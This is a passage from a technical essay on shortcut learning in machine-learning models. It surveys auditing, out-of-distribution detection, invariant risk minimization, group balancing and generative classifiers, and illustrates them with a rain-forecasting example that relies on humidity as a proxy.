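Their method replaces visual inspection with a comparison of three networks: the network under audit, one trained on the same task with data balanced by sex, and one trained to predict sex. The researchers divide the maps into regions and rank the regions by importance over the whole dataset. If the audited network's ranking resembles the sex predictor's, even after they account for its resemblance to the balanced network's, they take this as a sign of a shortcut.

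The method can find a proxy that people cannot see, but only if someone first suspects the attribute and labels it. Its successor, *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (Achara, Manickam and colleagues, 2026), has the same limitation. It shows that one average map can hide several patterns, each confined to a subset of the images and with its own error rate. Neither study tested whether auditors without the attribute labels would have found the proxy. Cropping out the side markers that the maps had highlighted did not improve the COVID-19 detectors' performance at other hospitals, which is indirect evidence that such auditors might not have found it.

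Even a complete map would not settle whether the rain model relies on a proxy. It would rank humidity first, and a meteorologist might see nothing wrong, because humidity does matter for rain.

### Why a detector of unfamiliar inputs stays silent

A developer may want to detect when a model meets data unlike its training data. Many detectors use the model itself. Some measure how far an input's internal features lie from those of the training cases, and others measure how uncertain the model is about its answer. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that neither quantity shows whether the data come from a different source. They trained a network to tell aeroplanes, cats and trucks apart, then used its features to detect pictures of dogs. Since the network had never needed to separate dogs from cats, their features overlapped,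 and the detector's AUC was 0.537, barely better than guessing.

Proxies create a harder case because the inputs may be familiar. Suppose that on a foggy morning the valley station reads 98% humidity, 8 °C and almost no wind, and that the coast has had many mornings with the same readings. A detector that calculates its score from the readings must give the valley morning the same score as those coastal mornings. If every combination of readings were as common in the valley as on the coast, the detector would raise an alarm equally often in both places. It can't detect the change from the readings alone, because the change is in p(y|x), the chance of rain given the readings.

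*Spurious-Aware Prototype Refinement for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes a milder version of the problem in images. A picture with a familiar background but no familiar objects is harder to flag as out-of-distribution than one with neither.

Including the model's prediction in the score helps detect some failures. Raonić, Mishra and Lanthaler (2025), in *Towards a Certificate of Trust*, estimate how likely an input and the model's prediction are to occur together. They trained a humidity forecaster on maps of South America and applied it to other continents. Their score rated all the maps from Africa and Asia as unfamiliar, and the forecasts there were poor. In a test on fluid flows, a score based on the input alone was highest for a set of flows that the model predicted badly, whereas the joint score tracked the errors well.

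But the model calculates its prediction from the input, so the joint score still depends only on the readings. On the foggy morning, the pair would be "humid air, rain forecast", one of the most common in the coastal records, so the score would not signal a problem.

Methods that rank models by their accuracy on unlabelled data have the same limit. Yu and colleagues tested ten of them on 29 datasets and measured the rank correlation between each predicted ranking and the true one, where 1 is a perfect match. The average correlation across methods was 0.71 on NICO++, a collection in which mainly the backgrounds change. It was 0.06 on waterbirds photographed on land, 0.04 on blond men in the celebrity photographs, and −0.25 on sick women in a collection of chest X-rays. They suggest that the cause is overconfidence. A model that has learned to associate blond hair with women can be very confident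 that a blond man is not blond.

### Predicting failure from training alone

In *Prospective Prediction of OOD Degradation from Source-Side Training Dynamics*, Monin (2026) looked for warning signs during training, before any failure was visible. The task was to sort handwritten digits into 0–4 and 5–9. Every training image had a coloured pixel in one corner that always matched the answer, and the out-of-distribution test used the same images without the pixel.

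In many runs of a small convolutional network, accuracy with and without the pixel rose together at first, and then a lasting gap opened. Monin recorded nine quantities at each training step, including the loss, the network's confidence and the size of its weight changes. A simple classifier had to predict from summaries of the last 100 steps whether a lasting gap of more than five points would open within the next 200.

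On runs it had not trained on, the classifier was right 74% of the time. A version that received only the number of training steps was right 50% of the time, which is chance because half of the cases were positive. On runs where no gap opened, the classifier gave a false warning in about 3% of time windows.

The warning signs carried over poorly to a different network design. Accuracy fell to 58% with all nine quantities and to 38% with only those that describe weights and gradients, but stayed at 65% with only confidence and related measures of the output.

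The experiment shows that signs of a coming failure can appear during training, but a developer could not yet use them as a warning. Monin needed the images without the pixel to determine when each run failed and to select runs for the classifier, and excluded runs that failed too early. The proxy was also extremely simple and perfectly predictive. It is unknown whether similar signs appear before a model comes to rely on humidity, which is right 90% of the time.

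### Invariant risk minimization

Training methods that try to avoid shortcuts also need information beyond the usual inputs and answers. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gets it from the division of the data into environments. Developers normally shuffle their data before splitting it into training and test sets, and the paper points out that this removes the information about which relations hold everywhere and which vary from source to source.

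Their method, IRM, treats a model as two steps. A function Φ turns the input into features, and a function w turns the features into an answer. If Rᵉ is the average loss in environment e, the objective is to

minimise Σₑ Rᵉ(w∘Φ), subject to w being the best final step for Φ in every training environment at once.

If the features include colour, and colour predicts the answer better in one environment than in another, the best final step differs between them, and the condition fails. Because this problem is hard to solve directly, the practical version lets Φ produce the answer itself, fixes w at the number 1, and adds a penalty:

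Σₑ [ Rᵉ(Φ) + λ · (slope of Rᵉ(w·Φ) at w = 1)² ]

The slope is zero only if scaling all the answers slightly up or down would not reduce the loss in that environment. A larger λ gives the penalty more weight relative to accuracy.

Arjovsky and colleagues tested this on Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits:

1. Give each digit from 0 to 4 one label and each digit from 5 to 9 the other.
2. Flip a quarter of the labels at random, so that shape gives the right label only 75% of the time.
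3. Colour each image red or green so that colour matches the label 80% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other.
4. In the test environment, make colour match the label only 10% of the time.

The penalty can be calculated for a rule that predicts the label by multiplying the colour by a number b, with label and colour each written as +1 or −1. With half the squared error as the loss, the slope is b² − b·r, where r is the correlation between colour and label. This correlation is 0.6 in one training environment and 0.8 in the other. Only b = 0, which ignores colour, makes the slope zero in both environments. At b = 0.7 the penalty is 0.07² + 0.07² = 0.0098. Shape has a correlation of 0.5 with the label in both environments, so a shape rule with b = 0.5 has no penalty.

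The colour rule has a lower loss than the shape rule, 0.51 against 0.75 when summed over the two environments. With λ = 100, the colour rule's total rises to 1.49, which is higher than the shape rule's. The table compares the accuracy of the networks the researchers trained with that of the best possible rule that ignores colour.

| Method | Training environments | Reversed colours |
|---|---|---|
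| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary training on grey images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible rule that ignores colour | 75% | 75% |

Compared with standard training, IRM was about 17 points less accurate where colour was reliable and about 50 points more accurate where it was reversed. It came within about six points of the network that never received colour, although nobody had specified which feature was the proxy.

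The method assumes that the core relation is the same in every environment and that the training environments differ enough to reveal everything that varies. For linear models, the proof requires more than d − k + d/k suitably varied environments, where d is the number of inputs and k is the number of independent features the model keeps. With ten inputs and five features, that means at least eight environments. Two were enough in the digit experiment, but the researchers could not prove a similar guarantee for neural networks.

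### Where the practical version fails

Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, reduced the digits to two yes-or-no signals, shape and colour, and found settings in which the practical version of invariant risk minimization does worse than ordinary training. In one of them, shape matches the label 90% of the time, while colour matches it 80% of the time in one training environment and 75% in the other.

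Take a rule that adds a times the shape signal and b times the colour signal. If r is again the correlation of colour with the label, the slope in an environment is zero when

a² + b² + 1.6·a·b·r = 0.8·a + b·r

With a = 0.625, the terms that contain r cancel, and b ≈ 0.331 balances the rest. The resulting rule uses colour but has zero penalty whatever the correlation, so the penalty would not detect it even with infinitely many training environments. The rule also has a lower training loss than one that uses shape alone, so the practical method selects it.

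When colour is right only 10% of the time, this rule has a loss of 0.38, compared with 0.28 for ordinary training and 0.18 for shape alone, which would have been the solution under the original objective. All three still give the same yes-or-no answers because shape has the larger weight, so the harm is misplaced confidence rather than lost accuracy. The equation also explains why Colored MNIST did not reveal the problem. A mixture of this kind exists only if shape is right more than about 85% of the time, and in that experiment it was right 75% of the time.

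*Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020) ran the original code on a different set of coloured digits and found no improvement over ordinary training, although training on grey images solved the task perfectly. *Out-of-distribution Prediction with Invariant Risk Minimization*, by Guo, Zhang and colleagues, found that performance can fall sharply when the proxy is strongly correlated with the answer.

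In 2020 Ishaan Gulrajani and David Lopez-Paz, who had both worked on IRM, compared specialised methods with ordinary training on standard benchmarks and found that ordinary training, when carefully tuned, matched them. Five years later, Yu and colleagues still concluded that no method had shown a significant improvement over it. The benchmarks may be part of the reason, since Salaudeen and colleagues argue that in many of them the proxy remains useful in the test.

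### Balancing the groups

A more direct approach is to change how much each training case counts. Shiori Sagawa and collaborators developed a well-known version in work published in 2020 and tested it on Waterbirds. The two types of bird and two backgrounds form four groups, and most photographs show the bird on its usual background. Their method trains the model to reduce the loss of whichever group currently has the highest loss:

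minimise max over groups g of (average loss in g)

Minimising the worst loss across environments gives more weight to photographs of waterbirds on land, because a model that names birds by their background does very badly on them. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that, under technical conditions, this objective leads to a solution that also fits some reweighted version of ordinary training. A simpler alternative gives every group equal weight from the start.

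The rain records show what balancing does. Take 1,000 coastal days, half of them rainy, with humidity right on 90% of both kinds:

| | Humid | Dry air |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | 450 days | 50 days |
| No rain | 50 days | 450 days |

If each of the four groups counts equally, humidity no longer predicts rain. The best rule is then to follow the index, which is right on 77.5% of days if its errors are independent of humidity's. The model's accuracy falls by 12.5 percentage points on the coast and rises by 42.5 in the valley. If the company balances the groups by discarding days, only 200 of the 1,000 remain.

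Balancing requires labels for both the proxy and the answer, and at least some cases in which the two conflict. Reweighting the examples could not have helped with the stars and moons, because location always matched shape.

In 2022 Polina Kirichenko and collaborators proposed a variant that takes less computation, **last-layer retraining**. The developer trains the whole network as usual, freezes everything except the last layer, and retrains that layer on a small balanced set. This can work if the network has learned the core variable but given it too little weight, as in some of LaBonte and Muthukumar's simulations. It cannot recover a feature that the network never learned.

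### Classifiers that model the whole input

Recent work has moved from ordinary classifiers, which estimate p(y|x) directly, to **generative classifiers**. A generative classifier learns p(x|y), how likely each possible input is for a given answer, and then chooses the answer that makes p(x|y)·p(y) largest.

Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, built generative classifiers from models that generate images or text. To classify an image, they add random noise, have an image model try to remove it once for each possible class, and choose the class with the smallest error. To classify a text, they put a marker for each class at the beginning in turn and choose the marker that makes the text most probable.

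They expected this to help because gradient starvation leaves an ordinary classifier with little to learn from once it gets the easy cases right. A generative model has to account for the whole image, so the background alone never reduces its loss to zero. In measurements on online comments, the corrections from typical cases quickly vanished in the ordinary classifier but persisted in the generative one, as expected.

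The table compares the two with a method that weights each class equally. The harder test is the worst-scoring group for the birds, celebrities and comments; a new hospital for the tissue images; and the worst region in a later period for the satellite images.

| Dataset | Ordinary, in-distribution | Generative, in-distribution | Ordinary, harder test | Class-balanced, harder test | Generative, harder test |
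|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.8% | 96.8% | 32.2% | 31.6% | 79.4% |
| Celebrity hair colour | 92.4% | 91.2% | 50.5% | 68.9% | 69.4% |
| Tissue images | 95.2% | 98.3% | 78.3% | 78.3% | 90.8% |
| Satellite images | 51.1% | 62.8% | 27.5% | 26.1% | 35.8% |
| Online comments | 90.6% | 79.8% | 53.3% | 58.1% | 61.4% |

The generative classifier did best on every harder test, although it was trained without information about the proxies. But on the comments, it lost almost 11 points in the training environment.

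The class-balanced column shows that on Waterbirds, balancing the classes without knowing the backgrounds did not help. The column does not fairly test last-layer retraining as Kirichenko and collaborators designed it, for two reasons. Li, Kumar and Pathak deliberately withheld the group labels, so the method could balance only the classes, and they trained all the networks from scratch. Their ordinary score on Waterbirds is 32.2%, far below the 70.8% in the experiments of Puli and colleagues, so scores from different setups are not comparable.

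A generative classifier's advantage over an ordinary one depends on a reliable core feature. Li, Kumar and Pathak showed this with a simple generative classifier that describes each class by a bell curve. Its weight on a feature is proportional to the distance between the class averages divided by the variance within a class. In their data, the core feature has averages of −1 and +1 and a standard deviation σ, and the proxy is right 90% of the time. The proxy contributes about 5% as much as the core feature to a typical decision when σ = 0.15, and 80% as much when σ = 0.6. In their experiments at σ = 0.15, the generative classifier did much better than the ordinary one on the cases where the proxy fails. At σ = 0.6, it did worse than the ordinary one everywhere.

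The proxy's amplification cancels out of this calculation, so a large background or a loud signal would gain no extra influence. But the same formula gives humidity nearly three times the weight it gives the rain forecaster's noisy index, so a generative classifier of this kind would still rely on humidity in the valley, like any other model. Generative classifiers also need a lot of computation, because they must evaluate every possible class for every input, and for images they must evaluate each class several times. Li, Kumar and Pathak call the amount of computation "currently impractically high".

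### When there is more than one proxy

Zhiheng Li and collaborators reported in 2023 that methods that reduce reliance on one shortcut can increase reliance on another. The rain forecaster example shows how this can happen.

Suppose the coastal station also records whether the wind blows from the sea. Wind direction correctly predicts whether it rains on 85% of coastal days but only 40% of valley days, because air also flows up the valley from that direction on fine afternoons. If the three signals make independent errors, the best coastal forecaster takes a majority vote of humidity, wind and index. It is right on 93.6% of days at the coast and 50.4% in the valley. The wind decides the forecast only when humidity and the index disagree, which happens on 28% of coastal days.

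The company now discovers that humidity is a proxy and removes it. The wind is the more reliable of the two remaining signals at the coast, so the best coastal forecaster follows it every day. This makes the model depend entirely on another proxy, and its accuracy falls to 85% at the coast and 40% in the valley. Balancing the data by humidity would not have removed the wind proxy either.

### What the data cannot settle

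Finding every proxy would require telling core variables from the rest, and data from one environment isn't enough to do that. Two worlds could have identical coastal records but differ in the valley. In the first, humidity stops being predictive there and the index stays accurate. In the second, humidity is predictive everywhere, but the index fails in the valley because it depends on how the coastal instruments were installed. Any training method would receive the same data in both worlds and produce the same model. That model would fail in the valley in the first world if it relied on humidity, and in the second if it relied on the index.

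Each method in this section relies on an assumption. IRM assumes that only the core relation stays stable across the training environments. If the training environments were two harbours where humidity had the same correlation of 0.80, IRM would not penalise a humidity rule with b = 0.8 and would keep it. Kamath and colleagues show that it is generally impossible to find the rule that holds across many environments from only a few of them, unless the environments meet further conditions. Group balancing requires a person to name the proxy. Generative classifiers tend to favour whichever variable agrees most consistently with the answer. This is often the core variable, but at the coast it is humidity.

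Knowledge of the physical process can supply information that the data lack. Climate modellers used it to choose relative humidity as an input for their networks, and researchers used it to infer that a forecast should still hold if the globe were flipped. Data from other sites can also supply this information, if someone has recorded which site each case came from.

### What would have exposed humidity

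For the rain company, the available tests would have given these results:

| Test | Result | What the company would learn |
|---|---|---|
| New days at the coast | 90% right | Nothing about the valley |
| Days from the other harbour | 85% right | Humidity still helps there |
| Raise the humidity reading, hold the index fixed | The forecast switches to rain | The model relies on humidity |
| Retrain without humidity | 77.5% right at the coast | Humidity improves coastal forecasts |
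| Days from the valley | 35% right | The model fails there |

Editing the humidity reading needs no new data and would have revealed before the move that the model relied on humidity. Only valley records with known outcomes could show how much accuracy would drop there, but a few dozen would be enough. On 30 valley days from separate spells of weather, a model that was still 90% accurate would get about 27 right, and this one would get about 10. The company would need both rainy and dry days in the sample, and it would learn much less from thirty mornings in a single foggy month because they would mostly repeat one another.

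Fixing the model takes far more data than showing that it relies on humidity. By the averaging rule from Li's analysis, valley days must make up more than 22.7% of the training data before the model stops following humidity. A company with three years of coastal records would need about 320 valley days, or it could weight the valley days it has more heavily. If it also gave the model each day's site as an input, the model could keep using humidity on the coast and switch to the index in the valley. It would then score 90% on the coast and 77.5% in the valley, but it would have no tested rule for a third site.

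The company would need a better measurement of rising air to exceed 77.5% in the valley. It could also choose its first valley records deliberately instead of taking days at random. If asked when humid air fails to bring rain, a meteorologist would have mentioned fog, and the company could have started with records from calm, clear nights.
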